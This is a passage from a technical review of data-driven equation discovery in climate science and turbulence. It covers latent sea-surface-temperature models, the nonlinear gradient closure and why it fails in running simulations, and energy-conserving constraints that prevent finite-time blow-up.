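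These diagnoses are plausible, but they rest on close inspection of one trial per condition, and the study does not test them by removing the suspected cause. They also cover only terms in the library. A researcher who checks all of them can rule out several ways of choosing the wrong terms, but still does not know whether the library was adequate.

### A three-variable model of the world's sea surface

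The same study ends with a real climate record of 1,400 weekly maps of global sea surface temperature from 1992 to 2019, each with values at 44,219 points. The library method cannot handle that many variables, so a neural network first condenses 52 weeks of temperatures from 250 randomly chosen points into three numbers, called latent variables. A second part of the network expands these into a complete map. Training minimizes both the mismatch between this map and the observed one and how far the three numbers depart from a sparse equation.

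Zhang, Li and Carvalho trained the network 150 times, each time with a new random set of points, and obtained 150 different sets of three variables. They kept the 107 whose maps had a relative error below 5 percent. For each they fitted equations with Bayesian-ARGOS and with SINDy, ran the equations forward and called them valid if the run stayed close enough to the network's own three numbers. Bayesian-ARGOS produced valid equations in 82 cases (77 percent) and SINDy in 64 (60 percent). As a share of all 150 trainings, that is 55 and 43 percent. They print one of the successful results:

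$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dz_1}{dt} &= 0.29 + 5.79z_1 - 1.63z_2 + 10.47z_3 \\
\frac{dz_2}{dt} &= -0.18 - 7.85z_1 - 8.26z_3 \\
\frac{dz_3}{dt} &= -0.06 - 8.61z_1 - 6.62z_3
\end{aligned}$$

The constants only shift the resting point. The behaviour around it depends on the nine weights of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ (two of them zero), and standard algebra turns these into a cubic equation for the rates at which solutions can grow, decay or turn:

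$$\lambda^3 + 0.83\lambda^2 + 39.02\lambda + 31.22 = 0$$

Its roots are −0.80 and −0.015 ± 6.24i. The first describes a disturbance that fades within a year or two. The other two together describe an oscillation of 6.24 radians per year. A full cycle is 6.28 radians, so the period is 1.01 years, as the study reports. The oscillation also fades, but takes about 46 years to lose half its amplitude.

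The cycle is seasonal, and the design made this very likely. The library for the final fit held only constants and first-order terms, so the equations had to be linear. A linear system of this type can only grow, decay or oscillate at a fixed period. Each oscillation needs two variables, so a three-variable system can have only one, and El Niño could not have appeared as a second cycle. The temperatures still included the seasons, and over much of the ocean the difference between summer and winter is the largest change in the record. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, and Zhang, Li and Carvalho do not state it. They compare their equations with an older tradition of linear models for sea surface temperature, but those models describe anomalies, or departures from the seasonal normal.

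The exercise does show that the method works on real data. The printed equations reproduce the length of the year to within about one percent, although the algorithm was not given it, and maps computed from them stayed stable for 250 weeks. The gap between 77 and 60 percent suggests that Bayesian-ARGOS is the more dependable way to fit equations to the network's variables, though SINDy's threshold was 0.8 in this test, high enough to delete all three constants in the printed equations. Testing whether the equations add anything to knowledge of the seasons would require comparing their forecasts with the average temperature for each week of the year, but the main results compare the two algorithms instead.

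### Libraries that grow and coordinates that the network finds

Researchers have two main replies to the criticism that people choose too much before the fit. One is to let the library change during the fit. Kulkarni started with an empty library and tried adding Legendre polynomials (a standard family of orthogonal polynomials) one at a time. The algorithm kept a new term if it reduced the error by at least a quarter, and after every tenth step it checked for terms that were no longer needed. Kulkarni tested this on noise-free data from a modified Lorenz system with a term $(xy)^2$. The algorithm found all the correct terms and no false ones, and gave $(xy)^2$ a weight of 0.97 instead of 1.

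This removes the need to fix the highest power in advance, but it does not help with the pendulum in syrup, because the algorithm can still add only polynomial terms. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) describes other methods that adjust constants inside a library term, such as the frequency of a sine, but someone has to include the sine in the library first. The paper concludes that sparse regression shifts the work of modelling from deriving equations to designing libraries.

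The other approach is to let a neural network find the coordinates, as in the model of sea surface temperature. This should help with systems like the rotated oscillator, whose law has few terms in one set of coordinates and many in another. But people still choose the library of candidate terms. For example, *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) trains a network to learn the coordinates and the weights together, but fixes the library before training.

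Learned coordinates also make it harder to draw conclusions from the form of the equation. According to *mLaSDI* (2025), a study of this type of network, the network is often flexible enough to represent complicated behaviour even when the equations for its latent variables must be linear. The complexity then moves into the translation between latent variables and maps, where no one can read it. A linear equation for three latent variables is therefore poor evidence that the ocean itself behaves linearly.

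The variables have no physical names either. In the equations above, $z_1$ is neither a temperature nor a current, but the output of a network that has processed 13,000 readings. Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025), who introduced this network in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, say that infinitely many sets of latent variables are equally valid. They applied it to the same temperature record and printed these equations:

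$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dz_1}{dt} &= 4.68z_2 - 2.37z_3 \\
\frac{dz_2}{dt} &= -3.10z_1 + 3.25z_3 \\
\frac{dz_3}{dt} &= 2.72z_1 - 5.55z_2
\end{aligned}$$

The library for Gao and colleagues' fit included quadratic and cubic terms, so here the linear form was a result and not a requirement. Apart from that form, their equations have little in common with those of Zhang, Li and Carvalho. Ye, Williams and colleagues (2025) give a third set in *PySHRED*, a software package for the method, fitted with 50 points instead of 250, in which all twelve weights are nonzero. Different weights alone don't mean that the equations contradict each other, because any mixture of the three variables would work as well and would have different weights. The equations can still be compared by the behaviour that mixing doesn't change. Those of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang, Li and Carvalho both have a one-year cycle,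 but the third solution grows in the former, doubling every 45 years, and decays in the latter with a time constant of 1.25 years.

Gao and colleagues interpret the growth as a global increase in temperature. The oceans did warm over those years, but these equations are weak evidence for it. None of the three variables appears in its own equation, and in any linear system of that form the growth rates add up to zero. Since the yearly cycle fades slightly, the third solution has to grow, at exactly twice the rate at which the cycle fades. The growth is also a small difference between large numbers. If the weight −5.55 were −5.64, a change of less than 2 percent, the third solution would decay and the yearly cycle would grow. The fit used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, so the procedure would normally delete a self-term as small as the growth rate, 0.015.

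### What named variables add in the Atlantic

Because learned variables can be hard to interpret, it is useful to know how much variables with physical names contribute to a prediction. *Memory compression and physical state augmentation favor different AMOC prediction tasks* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) tested this for the Atlantic overturning, the circulation that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. The study used 30 simulations from eight families of climate models. The prediction models learned from seven families and forecast the strength of the overturning in the eighth, so they could not succeed by memorizing the behavior of one climate model.

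In single-step forecasts, how much the added variables helped depended on how far ahead the model predicted. One year ahead, the past strength of the circulation was the best predictor. Twenty years ahead, a model given only that strength had an error of 1.595, while models also given the salinity, temperature and density of the North Atlantic had errors of about 1.30, almost a fifth lower. These variables therefore contain information about the distant future that the past strength of the circulation does not.

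The ranking changed when the models ran step by step, with each forecast feeding into the next. A model that used only the strength of the circulation and a compact memory of its past had the lowest average error at every forecast length up to 20 years. Its mean squared error at 20 years was 2.34, against 2.99 for the best model with physical variables. It did better in six of the eight families, which could easily happen by chance ($p = 0.31$), so Herrera-Marín calls it a strong default and not a proven winner. It was not included in the single-step test, so the two rankings do not cover the same models. The models with physical variables and a memory were also less stable. Small errors shrank from one step to the next in only about 4 percent of the states examined, compared with 64 percent for the model with one variable.

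Physical variables helped most in one family under strong warming and made long-range predictions less accurate for another. None of these models yields an equation that a person could read. The study therefore measures how much information the named variables carry, but does not determine which of them would appear in a law for the overturning.

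## Why did algorithms rediscover an old turbulence formula?

The choices people make before a fit can even determine what the algorithm has to predict. Ocean eddies are the clearest case, because the target is whatever smoothing removes from a detailed simulation. Several algorithms trained on such data have produced a formula that turbulence researchers derived by hand in the 1970s. The derivation takes a few lines and shows that the formula follows from the smoothing itself.

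### What smoothing removes

A detailed ocean simulation may store a velocity every 4 kilometres, and a coarse model every 30. To find out what the coarse model misses, researchers apply a filter, which replaces the velocity at each point with a weighted average over its surroundings:

$$\bar u(x) = \int G(r)\,u(x-r)\,dr$$

The weights $G$ add up to one. A box filter gives equal weight to everything within a window of width $\Delta$. A Gaussian filter uses a bell curve, and researchers usually set its variance to $\Delta^2/12$, the variance of the box, so that both filters smooth by about the same amount. After filtering, they keep only the values at the coarse grid points.

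The average velocity alone does not tell the coarse model how the flow will change. Moving water carries its own momentum, so the momentum that crosses a surface depends on the square of the velocity. Suppose that half the water in a window moves at 1 metre per second and the other half at 3. The average velocity is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares 1 and 9 is 5. A model that knows only the average therefore misses 1 unit. This difference is the subgrid stress:

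$$\tau_{xx} = \overline{u^2} - \bar u^2$$

It equals the variance of the velocity within the window. In two dimensions, with $u$ the eastward and $v$ the northward velocity, there are also $\tau_{yy} = \overline{v^2} - \bar v^2$ and $\tau_{xy} = \overline{uv} - \bar u\,\bar v$. A closure has to estimate all three from the filtered velocities.

### The derivation

Close to any point, a smooth velocity is nearly a straight line with a slight bend:

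$$u(x-r) \approx u - r\,u' + \tfrac{1}{2} r^2 u''$$

Averaging with symmetric weights cancels the term in $r$, and the average of $r^2$ is $\Delta^2/12$. This gives

$$\bar u \approx u + \frac{\Delta^2}{24}\,u''$$

The same rule applies to any smooth quantity, including $u^2$, whose second derivative is $2u'^2 + 2uu''$:

$$\overline{u^2} \approx u^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(u'^2 + u\,u''\right)$$

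Squaring the expression for $\bar u$ gives $u^2 + (\Delta^2/12)\,u\,u''$, apart from terms in $\Delta^4$. Subtracting this from the line above leaves

$$\tau_{xx} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(\frac{d\bar u}{dx}\right)^2$$

The last step also replaces $u$ with $\bar u$, which changes only terms in $\Delta^4$ and higher. The result also makes sense without the algebra. If the velocity varies linearly across the window, its variance is the squared slope times the variance of the position, and the variance of the position is $\Delta^2/12$.

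In two dimensions the same steps give a matrix:

$$\tau \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,A A^{T}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} \partial \bar u/\partial x & \partial \bar u/\partial y \\ \partial \bar v/\partial x & \partial \bar v/\partial y \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of $\tau$ is a sum of products of two velocity gradients. Turbulence researchers call this the nonlinear gradient model, which goes back to work by Leonard (1975) and by Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds (1979).

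A sine wave shows how good the approximation is. Take $u = \sin kx$ and a Gaussian filter with variance $\sigma^2 = \Delta^2/12$ and $\sigma k = 0.3$, which makes the wave about six filter widths long. The exact stress, with $s = (\sigma k)^2 = 0.09$, is

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-s}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-s} - e^{-2s}\right)\cos 2kx$$

The next term of the Taylor series, which the derivation above dropped, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta^2/12)^2(\bar u'')^2$. The values are:

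| | Where the velocity changes fastest | At the crest of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| True stress | 0.0824 | 0.0037 |
| First Taylor term | 0.0823 | 0 |
| Second Taylor term | 0 | 0.0037 |

At the crest the slope is zero, so the first term gives no stress. But the velocity falls off on both sides, so the water in the window moves at different speeds, and the second term accounts for this variation.

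There are no small eddies in this example. A coarse grid with two points per filter width would have twelve points per wave, enough to represent it well. The stress is nonzero only because the filter averages the velocity over a window in which it varies. A Gaussian filter weakens short waves without deleting them, so one can partly undo it, and the gradient formula does so approximately. For this wave, the formula recovers what the filter blurred but gives no information about eddies too small for the grid.

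### The same formula from different flows

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures* (2020), Zanna and Bolton simulated two simplified square oceans, one with a single layer and a 3.75-kilometre grid, the other with 15 levels and a 7.5-kilometre grid. They took 1,000 snapshots from each, four days apart, and smoothed them to 30 kilometres with a Gaussian filter. Their library contained derivatives and products of the velocities up to second order, a limit set mainly by computer memory. They admitted only terms that conserve the ocean's total momentum.

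The relevance vector machine, the Bayesian pruning method described earlier, had to pick terms for the eastward and the northward force separately. For the single-layer ocean, one term explained about 20 percent of the variance of each force and three terms about half. Six more would have raised the figure to as much as 80 percent, but Zanna and Bolton kept the short version. The formulas for the two directions fitted together into one symmetric matrix, although nothing in the set-up required this. For the ocean with 15 levels, the formula with five terms explained about 70 percent of the variance and was approximately

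$$\hat S = \kappa\,\nabla\cdot\left[\begin{pmatrix} -\zeta D & \zeta \tilde D \\ \zeta \tilde D & \zeta D \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\zeta^2 + D^2 + \tilde D^2\right) I\,\right]$$

Here $\hat S$ is the estimated force, $\zeta$ is the vorticity (the local rotation of the water), $D$ and $\tilde D$ measure how the flow shears and stretches the water, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the horizontal flow neither converges nor diverges, then $\partial \bar u/\partial x = \tilde D/2$ and $\partial \bar u/\partial y = (D - \zeta)/2$, with similar expressions for $\bar v$, and the bracket equals $2AA^{T}$. The formula is then the familiar gradient model with an adjustable strength $\kappa$.

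Zanna and Bolton noted the formula's relation to the gradient model, but their evidence could not show that the filter alone produced it. With the same filter, the formula's coefficient was $-4.87 \times 10^8$ square metres for one ocean and $-8.72 \times 10^8$ square metres for the other.

Karan Jakhar and co-workers tested the connection systematically in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*. They used three cases of two-dimensional turbulence, which differed in the length scale of the stirring and in the Reynolds number (the strength of the flow's inertia relative to viscosity), and three of convection between a warm lower plate and a cold upper one, the problem that Lorenz had reduced to three equations. The algorithm could choose from the 546 candidate terms for the stress and another 614 for the subgrid heat flux, with derivatives up to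 eighth order in both libraries. They also tried four filters, at widths that made the grid 4 to 64 times coarser than the original.

With three of the four filters, the algorithm returned the gradient model in all six flows. The table gives the number $n$ in the fitted coefficient $\Delta^2/n$ for turbulence, averaged over filter widths:

| Filter | Derived on paper | Large-scale stirring | Small-scale stirring | Large-scale stirring, higher Reynolds number |
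|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12 | 11.72 | 11.26 | 11.72 |
| Box | 12 | 11.38 | 10.95 | 11.37 |
| Gaussian, then box | 6 | 5.73 | 5.46 | 5.73 |

Changing the Reynolds number fivefold did not change these coefficients, but applying two filters in a row doubled them. The derivation predicts this doubling because the variances of the two filters add. The fitted coefficients are all slightly below the derived ones, and the gap shrinks as the filter gets narrower, as expected if the dropped terms in $\Delta^4$ are the cause. The agreement was weaker in convection, with fitted values as low as 9 where the derivation gives 12.

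The fourth filter deletes every wave shorter than a certain length and leaves longer waves untouched. The variance of its weights is undefined, so the Taylor derivation does not work. The algorithm found no usable formula for this filter, and adding terms did not raise the correlation above 0.4. It succeeded with the other filters, for which the derivation works.

Jakhar and co-workers also repeated the turbulence search with libraries of as few as three candidate terms, one of which represents ordinary friction, and the algorithm again selected the gradient term and left out friction. Numerical error is an unlikely explanation, since the results did not change when the team recomputed the derivatives and fluxes with a safeguard against errors that a finite grid can introduce.

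Zanna and Perezhogin (2026), in *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures*, returned to the ocean with data from a global climate model with a grid of a tenth of a degree. Their method combines genetic programming with linear regression and builds its own terms from velocities, derivatives and multiplication. It again produced the main part of the gradient model, along with a second term that they relate to another known type of closure. The data-driven version left out the part of the gradient model that depends on converging flow, and it matched the reference force better than the full gradient model did, perhaps because the omitted part adds small-scale noise.

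### Accurate on paper, unstable in a running model

Researchers test a closure in two ways. In an offline test, they feed it filtered data and compare its output with the reference stress. In an online test, they run it in a coarse model and check whether the model stays stable and produces realistic currents. The gradient model does very well offline, where its correlation with the reference stress was about 0.99 in the turbulence cases. But every online run with it failed, in all six flows and at every resolution, as small-scale noise grew.

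Zanna and Bolton had run into the same problem. When they put their single-layer formula into a simple ocean model with a 30-kilometre grid, it was unstable at the fitted strength. After some trial and error, they multiplied its output by 0.5. The model then ran, and its kinetic energy rose to about halfway between that of the plain coarse model and that of the detailed one. A neural network, damped by a factor of 0.7, came within about 5 percent of the detailed model. Because they had halved the strength fitted to the data, the version of the formula that worked in the ocean model was partly a product of tuning.

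For two-dimensional flow there is a likely reason for the instability, and one can prove it with matrices. The strain $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{T})$ describes how the flow deforms the water. The stress moves kinetic energy from the resolved flow to the unresolved scales at the rate

$$P = -\operatorname{tr}(\tau S)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A positive $P$ means that small scales drain energy from the large ones, and a negative $P$ means that they return some, which oceanographers call backscatter. Inserting the gradient model gives

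$$P = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\operatorname{tr}\left(A A^{T} S\right) = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\operatorname{tr}\left(A^2 A^{T}\right)$$

The second step works because the trace stays the same when one transposes a product or moves its last factor to the front. In two-dimensional incompressible flow, as much water enters any small area as leaves it, so $\partial \bar u/\partial x + \partial \bar v/\partial y = 0$ and the trace of $A$ is zero. Every two-by-two matrix satisfies $A^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A)\,A - \det(A)\,I$. With zero trace, $A^2$ is just $-\det(A)$ times the identity, and therefore

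$$\operatorname{tr}\left(A^2 A^{T}\right) = -\det(A)\,\operatorname{tr}\left(A^{T}\right) = 0$$

A numerical case confirms it. For

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the trace of $AA^{T}S$ is $5 + 2.5 + 2.5 - 10 = 0$. The formula predicts a substantial stress, but this stress always lies at an angle to the strain at which it does no net work. The resolved flow can neither lose energy to the small scales nor gain any from them, at any point or at any moment. Real two-dimensional turbulence does both, in different places.

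A high correlation does not rule out such a defect. If two patterns have a correlation of 0.95, the part of one that a linear fit to the other misses still has a standard deviation about 31 percent as large as that of the whole pattern. At 0.99 it is 14 percent. This remainder looks unimportant in a single comparison, but it may contain everything that moves energy between scales, and a running model adds its effect at every step. Correlation is also unaffected by constant offsets. For the sine wave, the first Taylor term correlates perfectly with the true stress, but it is zero at the crest, where the true value is 0.0037.

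Older closures have the opposite weakness. The Smagorinsky model, from 1963, treats small eddies as extra friction. Its correlation with the true stress is below 0.5, but it drains energy from the flow, and simulations that use it run stably. It often drains too much energy, and it cannot return any to the large scales.

The proof does not explain every failure. It applies only when the filter smooths in both directions, and in the convection cases Jakhar and co-workers filtered only horizontally. In those cases the formula transfers kinetic energy realistically but reproduces the return of potential energy from small to large scales poorly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.76. In three dimensions $A^2$ is not a multiple of the identity, yet the model is still unstable. Studies from the 1990s attributed this instability to too little friction or too much backscatter. Even in two dimensions,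 Jakhar and co-workers say only that the missing energy transfer is the likely cause.

Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*, put Zanna and Bolton's ocean formula into MOM6, a widely used ocean model, and found that it generated too much noise at scales close to the size of a grid cell. They smoothed its output by averaging each value with its neighbours four times, while a separate friction scheme removed energy at small scales. With these additions, the formula improved the average circulation and the distribution of energy in two idealized oceans compared with established schemes. One setting worked over a range of grid sizes because the formula's strength scales with the area of a grid cell. The more complex of the two oceans needed further changes to stay stable.

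The formula's small size may be as much to blame for its failings as the squared-error loss, which measures how well a model matches the stress but takes no account of energy. *Learning Closed-form Equations* describes a convolutional neural network that three of its co-authors had earlier helped train on two-dimensional turbulence with practically the same loss. The network reached a correlation above 0.95, transferred energy between scales accurately and ran stably. Unlike sparse regression, it could learn its own building blocks and was not limited to a few terms.

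### Adding energy to the selection criterion

In a 2025 sequel, *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh changed how they chose among the formulas. They extended the library to 930 terms, including some that depend on the recent history of the flow, and searched data from four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence. The regression still minimized the squared error of the stress, and a looser threshold still produced longer formulas. The researchers again looked for the bend in the accuracy curve, but their measure of accuracy now combined the correlation for the stress with correlations for the energy transfer, for its forward part and for backscatter.

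With the old curve, the bend was at the gradient model. With the new one, it moved to a longer formula:

$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2 \frac{\partial^2 \bar u_i}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2 \bar u_j}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}$$

The indices stand for the two directions, with sums over $k$ and $l$. The first term is the gradient model. The second is the next term of the Taylor series, which supplied the missing 0.0037 at the crest of the sine wave. It contains second derivatives, so the proof that no energy moves between scales does not apply to it. Loosening the threshold further added the third Taylor term.

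| Formula | Share of the true energy transfer (offline) | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First Taylor term | 0 | Unstable at every resolution |
| First two terms | About 62 percent | Stable if the grid captures over 80 percent of the enstrophy |
| First three terms | About 78 percent | Stable under the same condition |

Enstrophy, the average of half the squared vorticity, measures how much small-scale rotation a flow contains. In stable runs, both longer formulas matched the reference simulation's distribution of vorticity, including the rare extremes, which in this simplified atmosphere correspond to violent weather. Closures based on friction failed to reproduce those extremes in the two cases with small-scale stirring. The third term did not improve the online runs, so Jakhar and colleagues suggest that two terms may be enough in practice.

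Capturing 80 percent of the enstrophy is a strict condition. Suppose a flow consists of a long wave with 99 percent of the energy and a wave ten times shorter with 1 percent. For a given energy, enstrophy grows with the square of the wavenumber, so the short wave contributes slightly more than half of it. A grid too coarse to resolve the short wave would still capture 99 percent of the energy but less than half the enstrophy. Many climate models represent only the largest ocean eddies and probably capture less than 80 percent, although Jakhar and colleagues did not test an ocean model. They simulated idealized flow in a square without coasts or depth.

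The comparison supports the idea that the earlier runs failed because the gradient model lacked energy transfer. At the same resolutions and in the same flows, runs failed with only the first term and succeeded with the first two.

### The mathematics of the filter, or a discovery?

One reading is that the algorithm recovered the mathematics of the filter that people had chosen. The formula's coefficients depend on the filter and hardly at all on the flow. The same formula appears for momentum and for heat, and its derivation uses no law of fluid motion, so it would hold for the filtered product of any two smooth quantities, even random ones. On this reading, the formula's agreement with the data is evidence about Gaussian smoothing but is little evidence about the ocean.

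Jakhar and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have derived the longer formula decades ago, but they say AI played "a critical role" in finding it. They say no one had pursued the higher-order terms, partly because it was unclear why the gradient model failed and partly because modellers preferred stable friction-based closures. The search also compared the Taylor terms with hundreds of others and found no need for friction or for memory of the past flow. They recognized the extra term as part of the Taylor series only after the search.

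The claim to novelty needs some qualification. *Learning Closed-form Equations* cites papers from 2003, 2006 and 2008 showing that the gradient model transfers no energy in two dimensions, so at least that part of the failure was known. The idea of expanding the stress in successive gradients was not new either, since the 2025 paper cites G. L. Eyink's *Multi-scale gradient expansion of the turbulent stress tensor* (2006). Another algorithm had also come close to the two-term formula. The review *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) describes a closure for a simplified model of large-scale flow, found by combining genetic search with regression. That closure depended on higher-order derivatives, matched neural networks on the training flows and outperformed them on other flows. The new contribution of 2025 seems to be showing that the two-term formula runs stably and reproduces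 extremes.

The algorithm deserves only part of the credit. The regression had already produced the longer formula at a looser threshold, but the old criterion did not select it. It was selected because people decided that energy transfer should count. The algorithm showed that no other term in a large library did better. This is useful but less surprising than it sounds, because the full Taylor series reproduces the sine wave's stress exactly and leaves nothing for friction or memory to explain. The search would have been more informative if the series had not matched the stress exactly.

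The formula can be useful under either reading. A coarse model needs the filtered stress whatever its origin, and a closure with coefficients fixed by the filter width needs no tuning from one flow to the next. But the finding means that a good fit to filtered ocean data does not show that ocean eddies obey a newly found law. The same caution applies to other closures whose target comes from filtering products of two variables.

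The target also depends on the filter. Jakhar and co-workers computed the "true" stress from one snapshot of turbulence with each of their filters. The Gaussian and box filters gave similar maps, and applying both in a row gave the same features at about twice the strength. The filter that deletes short waves gave much finer and weaker features. A closure can therefore match one target almost perfectly and do badly against another. The physical equations do not determine which filter is right, and a coarse ocean model does not apply an explicit Gaussian filter as it runs, so the best filter for making training data is not obvious.

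The filter affects the makeup of the stress as well as its overall strength. The stress is the sum of a part from the filtered velocity alone, a part from its interaction with the removed motion and a part from the removed motion alone. For the Gaussian and box filters, the first part is the largest. The last part, which includes the effect of eddies that the coarse model cannot resolve, becomes more important as the filter widens. With a wide filter, a closure must therefore do more than recover a blurred wave, and the Taylor approximation is at its weakest.

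Judging closures by their online results avoids the need for a "true" stress. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD*, built a system in which AI agents propose closures and test each one inside a running flow simulation. The simulation can also calculate how small changes in a closure's constants would affect the result, and the agents use this information to tune the constants. Each closure is scored on how closely the statistics of the simulated flow match those of a reference, such as a more detailed simulation or an experiment. Matching the filtered stress improves the score only if it brings those statistics closer to the reference.

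People still have to choose the statistics, or at least the goal from which the agents derive them. The score also reflects the numerical errors of the solver and its grid, as Liu and colleagues note, so a closure may score well partly because it corrects those errors. Such a formula could work well in one model but be harder to interpret than the gradient model, in which every term has a derivation.

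## When is a learned model physically impossible, and can constraints prevent it?

A learned model is physically impossible when its equations lead to states that no real system could reach. A turbulence closure with this defect can fill a simulation with growing noise. A low-order model that runs by itself can fit its training data well and still have variables that become infinite in a finite time, which is called finite-time blow-up. Models with quadratic terms are prone to blow-up, and these terms are hard to avoid because the equations of fluid motion contain them.

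### A good fit that runs to infinity

One variable is enough to show the problem:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 0.1x^2$$

The first term pulls $x$ back towards zero and the second pushes it up. Below 10 the pull is stronger, so a run that starts at 9 decays. Above 10 the push is stronger. Substituting $u = 1/x$ gives $du/dt = u - 0.1$, which has the solution

$$\frac{1}{x(t)} = 0.1 + \left(\frac{1}{x_0} - 0.1\right)e^{t}$$

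If $x_0 = 11$, the bracket equals $-1/110$. The right-hand side reaches zero when $e^t = 11$, so $x$ becomes infinite at $t = \ln 11 \approx 2.4$.

As with the pendulum in syrup, a record of values between −3 and 3 does not show this. The quadratic term may even be an artifact of noise. Suppose the true law is $dx/dt = -x$ and noise leads the fit to add $0.01x^2$. The error in $dx/dt$ is at most 0.09 within the record, but every run that starts above 100 goes to infinity.

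Climate scientists usually add random noise to low-order models to represent weather and other fast processes. Even if $x$ starts below the threshold, the noise will eventually push it past, though this may take very long if the noise is weak. The model then has no long-term average to compare with observations.

### Terms that move energy without creating it

Two variables can interact through quadratic terms without this danger:

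$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y - bx^2$$

Define the energy as $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = x\frac{dx}{dt} + y\frac{dy}{dt} = -x^2 - y^2 + bx^2y - bx^2y = -2E$$

The quadratic terms cancel, so the energy can only fall, for any $b$ and any starting point. Any energy $x$ gains through $bxy$ comes from $y$. The cancellation depends on the minus sign of the $x^2$ term in the second equation. With $b = 1$ and $+x^2$ instead, a run that starts at $x = y = 2$ becomes infinite at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

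Loiseau and Brunton (2016), in *Constrained Sparse Galerkin Regression*, trace the rule to the equations of fluid motion. The quadratic term in those equations describes advection, the transport of momentum by the moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density, its effect on the total kinetic energy is

$$-\int \mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}\;dV = -\int \nabla\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|\mathbf{u}|^2\,\mathbf{u}\right)dV = 0$$

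The second integral is just the energy that the flow carries through the boundary, and Loiseau and Brunton neglect it. Advection therefore moves energy between places and between scales but creates none. If the variables of a small model are the coefficients of velocity EOFs, half the sum of their squares measures kinetic energy, and the model's quadratic terms should also redistribute this energy without creating any.

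For more than two variables, write $B_{i,jk}$ for the coefficient of $a_j a_k$ in the equation for $a_i$. The quadratic terms contribute a sum of triple products to the energy budget. This sum is zero for every possible state only if the coefficient of each triple product is zero. In *Stochastic Physics-Constrained Operator Inference for Complex Systems*, Mou (2026) proves that the rule is equivalent to these conditions, for any different $i$, $j$ and $k$:

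$$B_{i,ii} = 0, \qquad B_{i,ij} + B_{j,ii} = 0, \qquad B_{i,jk} + B_{j,ik} + B_{k,ij} = 0$$

Under the first condition, no equation may contain the square of its own variable, which is why $0.1x^2$ was dangerous in the one-variable model. The two-variable model meets the second condition, since $b - b = 0$. Lorenz's convection equations meet the third, because $-XZ$ in the equation for $Y$ and $XY$ in the equation for $Z$ cancel when each is multiplied by its equation's variable.

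A three-variable model has 18 quadratic coefficients, and the rule that quadratic terms must not change the sum of squares imposes 10 conditions on them, which leaves 8 free. Adding the nine linear coefficients gives 17, the number of unknowns in the three-variable example of *Ensemble Kalman Inversion for Sparse Learning of Dynamical Systems from Time-Averaged Data* (2020). The conditions are linear in the coefficients, so a least-squares fit can satisfy them exactly with little extra computation, which is how Loiseau and Brunton built them into SINDy. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) extends the rule to any nonlinear term of the form $S(\mathbf{x})\mathbf{x}$, where the matrix $S$ changes sign when transposed, because such a term also leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

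### The argument in climate science

The dispute began with empirical model reduction, a widely used way of fitting small climate models. *Data-Driven Non-Markovian Closure Models* (Kondrashov, Chekroun and Ghil, 2014) describes its steps. Researchers condense the data into a few EOF multipliers and fit their rates of change with constant, linear and quadratic terms by least squares. They then fit a second, linear equation to what the first missed, a third to what the second missed, and so on. They stop when the remainder shows no correlation from one time step to the next, and treat it as random noise. The extra layers give the model a memory of its past. In a comparison of El Niño forecasts from 2002 to 2011 that Kondrashov and colleagues cite, a model of this type had the highest overall correlation among the statistical models, and only a few large physical models did better.

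In *Fundamental limitations of ad hoc linear and quadratic multi-level regression models* (2012), Majda and Yuan proved that such quadratic fits for a single observed variable can blow up in finite time or become unstable in the long run. *An Ensemble Kalman Filter for Statistical Estimation of Physics Constrained Nonlinear Regression*, by Harlim, Mahdi and Majda (2013), adds that the failing models had matched a long record from the physical model with high accuracy. On the same test problems, Majda and Yuan had more success with a simpler regression that included cubic damping. Adding such a term, $-0.01x^3$, to the one-variable equation changes the rate at $x = 11$ from +1.1 to −12.2, and every run returns to zero.

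Majda and Harlim proposed a different remedy in *Physics constrained nonlinear regression models for time series*. As Harlim and colleagues summarize it, the model adds hidden variables to the observed ones and requires the quadratic interactions among all of them to conserve energy. The hidden variables matter because this requirement allows quadratic terms only with two or more variables.

Cubic damping and a hidden variable can amount to the same thing. Suppose $y$ in the two-variable model is hidden and reacts quickly, so that $dy/dt = -\gamma y - bx^2$ with a large $\gamma$. Then $y$ stays close to $-bx^2/\gamma$, and the equation for $x$ becomes

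$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx -x - \frac{b^2}{\gamma}\,x^3$$

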